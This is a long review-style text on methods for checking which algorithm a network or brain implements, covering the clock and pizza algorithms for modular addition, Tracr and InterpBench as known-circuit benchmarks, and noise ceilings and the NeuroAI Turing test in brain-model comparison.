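Each successive middle layer matched about three more iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the same layers would grow exponentially with depth. Three Newton iterations multiply the equivalent number of gradient steps by eight, so if one layer matches step 64, the next matches step 512, and a single layer can hardly perform the 448 steps in between. The transformers also converged about as quickly on data with a high condition number, where plain gradient descent is slow, as on well-conditioned data.

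Fitting an output layer at every depth might by itself have made predictions improve steadily from layer to layer, but those of LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, did not. The last layers are less informative because any method that has converged gives the least-squares answer.

This is good evidence that deep transformers trained on regression don't use plain gradient descent, but weaker evidence that they use Newton's method. Both measures compare only predictions, so neither tests whether the transformer holds anything like *M*, and another method that converges at a similar rate could match the transformer equally well. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues found a variant of gradient descent in 2024 that mimics Newton's method. Von Oswald and colleagues had also found that transformers can outperform plain gradient descent by correcting for curvature. The remaining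 disagreement is partly about how much one can modify gradient descent before it counts as a different method.

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) changes the task so that the transformer has to produce the coefficients step by step instead of predicting *y* directly. Finding gradient descent in this setting would not contradict Fu and colleagues, because a transformer that writes out intermediate estimates can take more steps than it has layers.

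These results may not apply to language models. Fu and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues, who concluded that language models learning in context behave like models fine-tuned by gradient descent, and Shen and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that real language models do not learn this way. The regression transformers were trained only on regression problems, which favours a specialised solver, whereas language models are trained on text. Language models are also sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. This is evidence against both Newton's method and gradient descent on all the examples at once, since they give the same answer in any order, but not against gradient descent on one example at a time.

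### The clock and the pizza

In modular addition, the network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by *p*, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers trained on this task place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the clock algorithm and described a rival, the pizza algorithm, which uses the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions.

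On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. In the pizza algorithm, the midpoint between the two positions lies at 15°, and doubling that angle also gives 30°.

| Sum | Direction of the midpoint | Distance of the midpoint from the centre | Answer after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0 | 15° | 0.97 | 1 |
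| 10 + 3 | 15° | 0.26 | 1 |
| 1 + 7 | None | 0 | Undefined |

The pizza algorithm is therefore confident when the two numbers are close together on the circle and fails when they are opposite each other. The difference appears in the logits, the scores that the network gives to each candidate answer *c*:

clock logit = cos(*v*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza logit = |cos(*v*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*v*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

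Here *v* = 2π*k*/*p*, where the whole number *k* is the frequency and sets the order of the numbers around the circle. Networks usually combine several circles with different frequencies, so one circle can give the correct answer for sums on which another fails.

Both algorithms can reach perfect accuracy and both use circular embeddings, so neither high accuracy nor a plot of the circle is evidence for the clock over the other algorithm. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found the circle and calls it a robust regularity, but finding the circle doesn't show which of the two algorithms a network uses.

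Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with standard attention to one with constant attention, with *p* = 59. They expected the constant-attention network to use the pizza algorithm. The clock algorithm must multiply parts of the two embeddings together, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

One of their measures, *gradient symmetricity*, is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of *a* and *b*. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so this similarity should be 1. The other, *distance irrelevance*, measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among inputs with the same *a* − *b*, relative to how much it varies across all inputs. It is low if the logit depends mainly on *a* − *b*, as the pizza formula predicts.

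| Measure | Typical of the clock | Typical of the pizza | Standard attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Well below 1 | Close to 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

They also removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network's embeddings and checked how well each formula predicted the resulting logits. The pizza formula explained 99.2–99.3% of the variance and the clock formula 75.4–75.6%. The two formulas share a factor, so the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the pizza formula exactly. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have been mistaken for good support for the clock.

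Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the standard attention a network kept. As this increased, the values measured in the trained networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza-like to clock-like, though some networks fell in between and may combine both algorithms. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task met the criterion for circular embeddings, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. Comparing a network with only two algorithms can therefore favour one of them even when the network uses a third.

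#### One algorithm after all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures. Two were the transformers with standard and constant attention. The other two had no attention, and received either the sum of the two embeddings or the two embeddings side by side. The networks without attention are useful reference points because their inputs have a known geometry. Sums of two points on a circle fill a disc, and pairs of points on a circle form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

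They grouped the first-layer units after the attention by frequency and looked at the weighted sums entering each group. In the standard-attention network that Zhong and colleagues had labelled a clock, these sums formed the same disc as in the pizza network, with over 99% of the variance in two dimensions, whereas the clock algorithm would have produced a circle.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, only the disc and the torus are possible. One condition is that each unit's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* with the same frequency. The clock needs waves in *a* + *b*, so this condition already rules it out. The evidence therefore comes from the disc found in the actual networks rather than from the theorem.

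They measured the distance between the architectures with maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. The values below are best compared within a row.

| Property | Standard and constant attention | Either of these and side-by-side embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Input that activates each unit most | 0.03 | 0.17–0.20 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.10–1.23 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.78 | 1.24–1.35 |

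Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of transformer are very close on every measure. The first two rows support this, but the third does not. Gradient symmetricity overlaps between the two groups, so it can't classify every network, but a gap of 0.78 is large. Gradient symmetricity also depends on the whole path from embedding to output, so networks with the same disc in the first layer could still differ in how they use it. Some first-layer units with standard attention responded partly to *a* + *b*, as the clock predicts. The labels therefore don't divide the networks cleanly into two groups, but it is too early to say that all the networks compute the sum in the same way.

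The answer also depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes clock and pizza as two versions of one algorithm, which approximates the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. With *p* = 59, a unit of frequency 15 responds to numbers about four apart, so it narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number. Units with other frequencies narrow it in other ways until one answer stands out.

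A more detailed description can also reveal gaps in both accounts. Zhong and colleagues listed the outputs of the layer after attention for every possible input to check that it doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this treats the layer as a black box, and tries to explain how the layer does the doubling.

### Compiling a program into a network

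In both disputes, researchers cannot independently check which algorithm is right, so they cannot tell how often their measurements lead them to choose the wrong one. To find out, they need networks whose algorithm they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a program directly into the weights of a transformer, without training.

The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations transform the value at each position separately, as the feed-forward layers do. Others select positions and average their values, as attention does. One example program calculates, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Its two variables are a marker for whether each token is "x" and the running share.

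Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws up a graph of the program's operations and their dependencies.
2. It works out which values each variable could take.
3. It translates each operation into a block of a transformer. Here, a feed-forward block marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
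5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the activations that pass from layer to layer.
6. It converts the result into ordinary weight matrices.

The activations in the example have 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each of the two variables. A researcher therefore knows which layer computes each variable and where the network stores it. If a method can't find the "x" marker in this network, the method is at fault.

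Tracr's networks have mostly zero weights and activations, and no two variables share a dimension, so researchers can't learn much from them about how a method would perform on trained networks. Lindner and colleagues stored the variables more compactly by training a projection into fewer dimensions, but this doesn't change the network's structure, and components that were entirely zero stay in place.

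Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used the tidiness of Tracr's compiled weights to train a model that recovers programs from them. The model reproduced over 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of the programs it produced behaved the same as the originals. It learned only from Tracr's output, so these figures don't show how well it would do on weights produced by training.

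### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more natural networks by training them to follow a known algorithm. Their benchmark has 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. For each one, they decided in advance which components would carry out which part of the algorithm, and trained it to meet three requirements:

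- The network gives the right answers.
- When the researchers swap activity in a component of the circuit, the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.
- When they swap activity in any other component, the answer stays the same.

An earlier training method lacked the last requirement. Suppose one unit computes the answer, 3*x* + 2, a second adds *x* to the output, and a third subtracts it. The network answers correctly, and every swap of the first unit works, but the other two units also affect the output. If *x* is 1 and a swap gives the second unit its value for *x* = 5, the output is 9 instead of 5, an error that the last requirement penalises.

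The finished networks passed both kinds of swap perfectly on validation data. In the 17 networks that Gupta and colleagues examined in detail, swapping any single component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of answers. When they replaced all the outside components with their average activity, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks. On the two tasks with numerical answers, it was 0% and 52.5%, counting an answer as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. Accuracy may have fallen only because changing so many components pushes a network into an unfamiliar state. Still, the circuit is known only in the sense that no outside component matters much by itself.

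#### How well methods find the circuits

Gupta and colleagues tested methods that search for circuits automatically. Since they knew which connections belonged to each circuit, they could count the true connections a method found and the false ones it included. Both counts depend on how strict the method is, so they plotted the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate and used the area under the curve. This area equals the probability that the method ranks a random true connection above a random false one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

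ACDC works backwards from the output and removes connections when doing so makes little difference. Subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, and a refined version averages gradients over several points. The table compares the other methods with ACDC on 16 networks.

| Rival method | Chance that ACDC has the higher score | *p*-value |
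|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, by component | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, by connection | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Edge attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.56 | 0.099 |

ACDC is clearly better than subnetwork probing by component and basic edge attribution patching. Gupta and colleagues also call it better than subnetwork probing by connection, but the difference is tiny, and its *p*-value of 0.028 would not be significant after correcting for just these four tests. They describe the version of edge attribution patching with averaged gradients as just as good as ACDC, but a non-significant difference on 16 networks is too little evidence for that conclusion.

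#### Does success carry over to ordinary networks?

Success on compiled networks poorly predicts success on trained ones. ACDC usually found circuits in Tracr's networks at least as accurately as in the InterpBench networks for the same tasks, so a compiled network can make a method look better than it is. The ranking of methods can also change. An earlier comparison, which included some Tracr networks, had found subnetwork probing about as good as ACDC.

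Gupta and colleagues tested how closely each kind of network resembles an ordinary one. They ran ACDC at different levels of strictness, disabled everything it rejected, and recorded the accuracy that remained. Averaged over five tasks, the results for InterpBench networks correlated at 0.80 with those for ordinarily trained networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr networks. InterpBench networks are therefore the better guide, although five tasks are few. Networks trained without the third requirement had an even higher correlation, 0.86. The difference is too small to mean much, but forcing a network to have a clean circuit may also make it less natural.

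Failure on a known network seems more informative than success. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the simple circuits in these networks won't give faithful results on large language models. This is reasonable as long as the failure isn't a side effect of how the researchers made the network. Gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because training had pushed both kinds of swap to perfect accuracy. The small gradients could explain why basic edge attribution patching did badly, and the method might do better on an ordinary network.

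Researchers can instead test a method against circuits found by hand in ordinary networks, but these circuits may be wrong. Gupta and colleagues checked a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and found that some components outside it affected the output more than some inside it, so a method that disagreed with that circuit might be correct.

### Recognising a known network from its activity

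Similarity scores also need positive controls. Neuroscientists often compare artificial networks with brain recordings and treat the highest-scoring network as the best model of the brain. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain recordings with activations from known image networks to test whether the right network would score highest.

They used six candidates: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent network called CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Each also served as a target, from which they sampled 3,000 units per layer. The matching candidate had the same architecture and training data as the target but different starting weights, except for the MLP-Mixer, where it was an identical copy. There was no noise, so the test was much easier than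 one with real recordings.

One study used regression to predict each target unit's activity from a candidate network's activations, and scored the candidate by the median correlation between predicted and actual activity on held-out images. The right architecture scored highest for most layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. When the target was ResNet18, the recurrent CORnet-S sometimes scored highest. ResNet18 has no recurrent connections, so a researcher who didn't know the target would have wrongly concluded that it was recurrent. CKA gave the highest score to the right architecture for every target in this test, though some wrong ones came close.

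To measure how clearly the right candidate stands out, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

index = (score of the match − mean score of the others) / (score of the match + mean score of the others)

Suppose the matching network scores 0.80 and the other five score 0.82, 0.60, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.50. The other five average 0.60, so the index is 0.20 / 1.40, or 0.14. Because the index uses this average, it is positive even though one of the five scores higher than the matching network. Researchers should therefore also report the highest score among the other networks.

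The index was higher for deeper layers, and higher for natural photographs and pictures of objects than for images of texture and noise. Han and colleagues therefore recommend more natural images. But the texture and noise set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000. Chance CKA is high when there are few inputs, so some of the difference may come from the number of images rather than their content.

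Scientists rarely have a system's exact architecture among their candidates, and more often want to know whether the system uses a general mechanism such as attention. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, none of which was among the candidates. The table shows how many layers had no significant difference between the two groups' scores.

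| Target | Type | Regression | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Convolutional | 3 | 1 |
| ResNet34 | Convolutional | 6 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 1 | 7 |

Even where the averages differed, the two groups often overlapped, so the result could depend on which networks a researcher included. Architecture is also only a rough guide to the algorithm, because networks with the same architecture can learn different algorithms for the same task.

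Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet's regression scores for recordings from the monkey visual cortex were as high as its scores for another AlexNet, or slightly higher. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable because the images and recordings differ. But if AlexNet scores as well for the visual cortex, which is not an AlexNet, as it does for a true match, a high regression score is weak evidence that a model works in the same way as the brain.

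## How comparing a model with a brain differs from comparing two models

Han and colleagues sometimes failed to recognise a known network even with thousands of noise-free activations from each layer. Brain recordings are much poorer data, and researchers cannot run some of the checks on a brain that they can run on a network.

| Property of brain work | Effect on the score | What researchers can do |
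|---|---|---|
| Responses to the same stimulus vary | Every model scores lower, even a perfect one | Divide by a noise ceiling |
| Recordings cover few neurons | Debiased CKA and predictions of the model from the brain are too low | Correct for the missing neurons, or pool neurons from several animals |
| Experiments use few stimuli | Ordinary CKA is too high, and regression scores on held-out stimuli are too low | Debias the score, and collect more stimuli |
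| Each measurement averages over time or over many neurons | Some variables disappear, and different mechanisms look alike | Average the model's activations in the same way |
| Individuals differ | No model can match all of them perfectly | Compare individuals with one another |
| Most connection weights are unknown | A high score may come from activity that no later area uses | Look for anatomical evidence |
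| Few interventions are possible | The score remains a correlation | Stimulate or silence neurons, or design new stimuli |
| No untrained brain exists | Nobody can tell how much of the score comes from innate structure | Randomise the model instead |

### The noise ceiling

A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture. Experimenters average over repeated showings, but some noise remains, so even a model that gave the neuron's true mean response to every picture would not correlate perfectly with the recorded averages. The noise ceiling is the correlation that such a model would be expected to reach.

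Let *S* be the variance of the true responses across stimuli and *N* the variance of the remaining noise. Two independent sets of recordings would correlate at *S*/(*S* + *N*), which is the reliability of the recordings. The ceiling is the correlation between the true responses and one set of recordings, which is the square root of the reliability because only one side of the comparison is noisy.

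Suppose a researcher shows each image 20 times.

1. Split the showings of each image into two halves of ten, average each half, and correlate the two averages across images. Say that this split-half reliability is 0.60.
2. An average over all 20 showings is less noisy than an average over ten. The Spearman-Brown correction, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), estimates its reliability as 1.20/1.60 = 0.75.
3. Take the square root to get the ceiling, 0.87.
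4. Divide the model's correlation with the recorded averages by the ceiling. A raw correlation of 0.52 on held-out images becomes 0.60.

Dividing by the reliability instead of its square root would give 0.69, which is too high. Some researchers also square the corrected correlation to get the share of explainable variance that the model explains, here 36%. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reported this share, while *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), which used the Brain-Score benchmark, reported the median correlation over neurons. Readers need to know which convention each paper uses before comparing their scores.

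A model's activations have no noise, but a regression fitted to noisy recordings picks up some of their noise. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, therefore fit the regression separately on each half of the data and correlate the two sets of predictions. They then divide the raw score by the square root of the product of this correlation and the reliability of the responses.

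The numerator uses half of the showings, but the denominator can include the Spearman-Brown correction. With a split-half reliability of 0.60, a perfect model would then score √0.60/√0.75 = 0.89 instead of 1. The error matters less when researchers compare models with animals, because it lowers both scores.

Dividing by a low ceiling can inflate chance correlations. A neuron with a split-half reliability of 0.05 has a ceiling of 0.31, so dividing by it would turn a chance correlation of 0.10 into 0.32. If the split-half correlation is negative, the ceiling is undefined. Researchers often leave out such neurons, and the score then describes only the reliable ones.

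#### Estimating the ceiling from subjects

Researchers who use RSA usually estimate the ceiling from the agreement between subjects. For a lower bound, they correlate each subject's table of distances with the average of the other subjects' tables. For an upper bound, they include the subject's own table in the average. The lower bound underestimates the ceiling because the average of the other subjects' tables still contains noise, and the upper bound overestimates it because the average includes some of the subject's own noise.

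Suppose ten subjects share a geometry that accounts for 20% of the variance in each subject's table, and the rest is independent noise or individual variation.

| One subject's table compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Another subject's table | 0.20 |
| The average of the other nine (lower bound) | 0.37 |
| The true shared geometry | 0.45 |
| The average of all ten (upper bound) | 0.53 |

Papers define the upper and lower estimates differently. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) use the comparison of each subject with the average of the others as the upper estimate, and the comparison between pairs of subjects as the lower one. A model that scored 0.37 in this example would reach the top of their range but only the bottom of the usual one.

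A ceiling estimated in this way treats real differences between individuals as noise. Feather and colleagues separate these differences from noise by dividing the RSA score between two animals by the square root of the product of the animals' split-half reliabilities. If the result is still below 1, the animals' geometries probably differ.

### A reference for networks without noise

A comparison between two deterministic networks needs no noise ceiling, because each network gives exactly the same activations every time it receives the same input. But a similarity score of 1 is still the wrong upper reference point, because two copies of a network trained from different random seeds do not match perfectly.

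In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) measured how well one network's activations predict another's in a simulated population of image networks. The networks differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. In the middle layers, linear regression from one network to the same layer of another was only moderately accurate. The networks had neuron-like noise, but a better mapping predicted the same activations substantially more accurately, so noise was not the main problem.

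Suppose regression explains 70% of the variance between networks that differ only in their random seed, and 68% between two different architectures. The architectures are then nearly as similar as copies of the same network, although 68% might look mediocre on its own. The seed-to-seed score serves as a baseline, as the similarity between animals does in brain research, but Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that seeds may vary in different ways from animals.

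### Small samples and blurred measurements

An experimenter with limited recording time must choose between more stimuli and more repetitions. Xiong and colleagues found that, for the distance they studied, showing each stimulus once is enough for an unbiased estimate if the noise is independent across neurons, and showing it twice is enough if the noise is correlated. They recommend using similar numbers of stimuli and neurons. With 1,000 stimuli and 20 neurons, for example, doubling the stimuli hardly helps, while doubling the neurons helps a great deal.

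More data of the same kind can't undo blurring. A voxel in functional MRI pools the activity of many thousands of neurons. Suppose half of them are active when *a* equals *b* and the other half when *a* and *b* differ. The total is the same in both cases, so the recording doesn't reveal whether *a* equals *b*, even though every neuron encodes it. Blurring can also make models look alike. If mainly brightness survives the averaging, all models that preserve brightness will fit about equally well.

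Averaging over time can hide the order of an algorithm's steps. The 2019 Brain-Score work averaged each neuron's response between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. An animal that compared *a* with *b* and then, 50 milliseconds later, *c* with *d* could give the same averages as one that made both comparisons at once.

Slow signals also need a different baseline. When someone listens to a story, neighbouring measurements of their brain activity resemble each other, so two unrelated slow signals can easily correlate by chance. Shuffling the time points removes this slowness and makes the baseline too easy to beat. Shifting the whole recording in time keeps the slowness and breaks only the link with the story.

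### The fitted mapping

Most brain scores come from a regression that predicts each neuron's response from a model's activations. Activations that don't help the prediction don't lower the score. Suppose a monkey has learned the equality task and one of its brain areas holds only the two equalities. A model layer holds the same two variables in two units and unrelated quantities in 98 others. The model predicts every neuron perfectly, but the neurons predict only two of the 100 units, so the reverse regression explains an average of 2% of the variance in each unit.

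A flexible regression can also amplify a weak signal. If the left equality accounts for a thousandth of a layer's variance, the regression can scale it up to match a neuron that responds to little else. This flexibility may be one reason very different networks get similar scores. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with the human inferior temporal (IT) cortex and found that all of them predicted it well after training and fitting.

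Two models with the same average score can predict different parts of the brain's activity. If the two equalities each account for half of the response variance, a model that predicts only the left equality and one that predicts only the right both explain 50%. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) therefore examines which dimensions of the brain's responses each model recovers, and applies the same analysis to pairs of brains.

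#### Predicting the model from the brain

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) measured how well neurons in the macaque IT cortex predict the units of a model. Predictions between two monkeys were about equally good in both directions, but predictions between models and monkeys were not. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the models contain activity with no counterpart in IT. They call the units that IT can predict "common" and the others "unique", and report that the common units are the ones related to behaviour.

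The comparison between monkeys is a useful control, but it supports this conclusion only if the numbers of predictors are similar. If 100 neurons are recorded in each of two monkeys, each set should predict the other about equally well. A model with thousands of units has an advantage in predicting 100 neurons, and those neurons may fail to predict a model unit if nobody recorded its counterpart in the brain.

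The reverse score is also misleading by itself, because it favours simple models. If all of a model's units encoded brightness, brain responses would predict them very well. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) reports scores in both directions and a combined score that penalises a difference between them.

#### How strict the mapping should be

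Restricting the mapping can also expose mismatches. One-to-one matching pairs each model unit with a single neuron, and soft matching extends this to populations of different sizes. But a mapping can be so strict that it fails even between two members of the same species, whose neurons need not correspond one to one.

Thobani and colleagues propose using the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's brain activity from another's as accurately as possible. They also measured specificity, which is high when the same brain area looks similar across subjects and different areas look different. In their simulated networks, soft matching did badly because it missed similarities between copies of the same layer. A mapping made of a seven-layer neural network predicted activations very well but made different layers look too much alike.

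The best mapping accounted for the activation function, the non-linear step at each unit. It undid this step in one network, applied a linear map, and reapplied the step to predict the other network. An approximate version also gave the best predictions for recordings from 31 mice. In human functional MRI it was no better than ordinary linear regression, perhaps because blurring hid the effect of the non-linear step.

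Thobani and colleagues used regression in both directions to test networks whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex. Prediction from model to brain hardly distinguished these networks from ones without a spatial layout, but prediction from brain to model clearly favoured some of them. This agrees with earlier results from one-to-one matching. However, a spatial layout may make neighbouring units respond alike, which could make them easier to predict whether or not the network resembles the brain.

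### The NeuroAI Turing test

Brains of the same species also differ from one another, by an amount that depends on the area. Using their corrected CKA, Chun and colleagues found that the similarity between two monkeys was about 0.6 in V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), 0.45 in V4 (an intermediate area) and 0.3 in IT. The scores of two image networks fell by a similar factor from V1 to IT. Relative to another monkey, the networks are therefore about equally good models of both areas, although their raw scores are much lower for IT.

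Feather and colleagues turn this comparison into a criterion for success, which they call the NeuroAI Turing test. It extends Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine be judged by whether people can tell its behaviour from a human's.

1. Choose a measure and compute the distance between every pair of animals, with a correction for noise.
2. Compute the distance between the model and each animal in the same way.
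3. Compare the two sets of distances with a statistical test. The model passes if there is no significant difference and its distances are not systematically larger than those between animals.

A model of a single brain area can be tested on that area's activity alone, but a model of a whole organism also has to match the organism's behaviour. Feather and colleagues collected results from several areas.

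| Recordings | Best models relative to other individuals |
|---|---|
| Macaque IT, images of objects | About 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex | Nearly 90% |
| Rodent medial entorhinal cortex | Close |
| Macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex | Far below |
| Human auditory cortex, compared by RSA | Clearly below |

For the macaque IT data, they used a feedforward network inspired by ResNet-18 and fitted linear mappings at several times after the image appeared. They conclude that models have nearly exhausted this dataset and that the field needs harder ones. The 90% is a share of the similarity between animals, not of the variance. If one monkey's responses predict another's with a correlation of 0.80, the model reaches 0.72, which explains 52% of the variance. Strictly, a model at 90% passes only if the remaining gap lies within the variation among animals.

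#### Objections

One objection is that the test is too lenient, because poor data make animals look less alike and so lower the standard a model must meet. *Task-Optimized Convolutional Recurrent Networks Align with Tactile Processing in the Rodent Brain* (2025) applied the test to mice using their whiskers and found an average similarity of only 0.175 between one animal and the pooled neurons of the others. Feather and colleagues reply that the datasets are at fault, and that researchers can estimate how the similarity between animals would grow with more neurons or stimuli. They expect it to approach 1 in mouse visual cortex. This reply seems right, but it means that a model that passes now may fail with better recordings.

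The statistical test makes the comparison more lenient still, because a non-significant difference counts in the model's favour. Recordings from two monkeys, as in Chun and colleagues' data, give at most two distances between animals and two between the model and an animal. Four numbers can be split into these two groups of two in only six ways, so a two-sided rank test can't return a *p*-value below 0.33. The result then depends entirely on comparing the averages, with no measure of the uncertainty in that comparison.

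A model can also resemble each animal more than the animals resemble one another. In the example with ten subjects, a model with exactly the shared geometry would correlate at 0.45 with each subject, while pairs of subjects correlate at 0.20. Feather and colleagues compare this to the wisdom of crowds. Such a model may describe the species well, but a model that captured only part of the shared geometry could also correlate above 0.20 with each subject.

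The test could mislead if animals used different algorithms. If one monkey solves the simplified equality task by counting and another by comparing pairs, their representations may be far apart. A model that uses neither algorithm could then be as close to each monkey as the monkeys are to each other. Feather and colleagues recognise that strategies vary in complex tasks, and recommend measures that identify what individuals share.

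Some critics worry that researchers will optimise models for the score instead of for what it is meant to measure. Feather and colleagues answer that the test works with any measure, and that brain scores have mostly levelled off or fallen as models improved. The test's openness to any measure is also a weakness, because a model can pass with one measure and fail with another. A score near 1 doesn't guarantee that the task variables are present, as Cloos and colleagues showed by optimising random numbers.

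### Patterns across brain regions

Höfling and colleagues compared 47 image and video models with functional MRI recordings from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. The best models matched or exceeded the similarity between people in almost every visual region when compared using linear regression, but not when compared using RSA. Even with RSA, several quite different models were statistically equivalent to the best one in most regions.

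To separate these models, Höfling and colleagues looked at how each region relates to all the others. They used one person's activity in a region to predict another person's activity in every visual region, and called the resulting list of scores an alignment pattern. They then computed the same kind of list for a model layer and correlated the two.

| Predictor | Score for V1 | Score for V4 | Score for a late region |
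|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Both models predict V1 equally well, but model B also predicts the late region, which a good model of V1 alone should not do.

The patterns were consistent from person to person and differed between regions. In six regions, they resembled the pattern of anatomical connections in scans of 1,065 other people more closely than expected by chance. No model reproduced the patterns as well as another person's brain did. Models in the V-JEPA family, which learn from video, had the highest scores overall but matched the patterns poorly in most regions. Requiring a good match to the patterns as well as a high score sharply reduced the number of candidate models.

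Comparing two people's brains has an advantage over comparing a model with a brain, because the same scanner has measured and blurred both people's activity but not the model's activations. Part of the agreement between people may therefore come from the measurement. Researchers could check this by averaging a model's units into artificial voxels and adding noise, and by testing whether a network with known correspondences to simulated brain regions would pass the comparison.

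*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) combined a test of patterns across brain regions with prediction tests and demanding baselines, including random features and the model's own features shifted in time. None of the 146 combined results for language models passed. As a positive control, Jia used brain recordings in place of a model. In one dataset, recordings from repeated sessions passed the pattern test on all nine versions of the measure. In another, which compared different people, the recordings passed on none, so a model's failure on that dataset is not informative.

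Jia also found that only 35 of 414 prediction results had positive raw correlations. The features may simply have predicted these recordings poorly. If so, the study can't show whether stronger predictions would survive the same baselines. Jia therefore limits the conclusion to the data and models tested.

### Inferences open to only one kind of comparison

Researchers can't run interchange interventions on a brain as they can on a network. They can stimulate or silence some neurons, but they can't give a whole area the exact activity it had for another stimulus. They can therefore test whether an area matters for a task, but not whether a variable in that area has its precise role in the hypothesised algorithm. They also can't trace which part of the activity later areas use, because most of the brain's connection weights are unknown.

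Stimuli designed with a model offer a partial substitute. Feather and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used models to create images that strongly activated chosen neurons. When this works, it is good evidence that the model's predictions extend to unfamiliar images. But a new image changes activity throughout the visual system, so the experiment doesn't isolate a variable.

A brain also has no untrained copy to use as a baseline. A newborn animal's brain is not equivalent, because evolution and development before birth have already shaped it. Randomising the model shows whether training made the model more like the brain, but not how much of what the two share was learned by the brain.

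We don't know the algorithm of any brain, so the nearest positive control is an artificial network with a known algorithm, whose activations have been sampled, blurred and made noisy to match a real recording. If an analysis can't identify the algorithm in those data, it is unlikely to identify one in a brain.

Agreement between a network and a brain is better evidence that the task itself favours a certain representation than agreement between two networks is. Two networks often share an architecture, a training set and a learning procedure, any of which could make them alike, whereas a brain shares much less with a network. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops a related idea, that hard tasks have few efficient solutions and so push different systems towards the same one. Brains and networks are not fully independent, however, because the designers of convolutional networks borrowed from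 what neuroscientists knew about the visual cortex. Höfling and colleagues add that moderate agreement may reflect only the statistics of natural scenes, which brains and models could both represent but process with different algorithms.

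## Why untrained networks predict brain activity

Untrained models often predict brain recordings surprisingly well when researchers fit them the same way as trained ones. Some researchers have concluded that certain architectures are brain-like before training. Later work has mostly found simpler explanations in the texts and images that people saw or in how researchers split and scaled the data.

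### The argument from untrained language models

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues fitted 43 language models to three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening to English. GPT2-XL scored highest, and in one dataset it explained all the variance that the noise ceiling allowed. Untrained models also did well, and training multiplied their scores by only about 1.5 on average.

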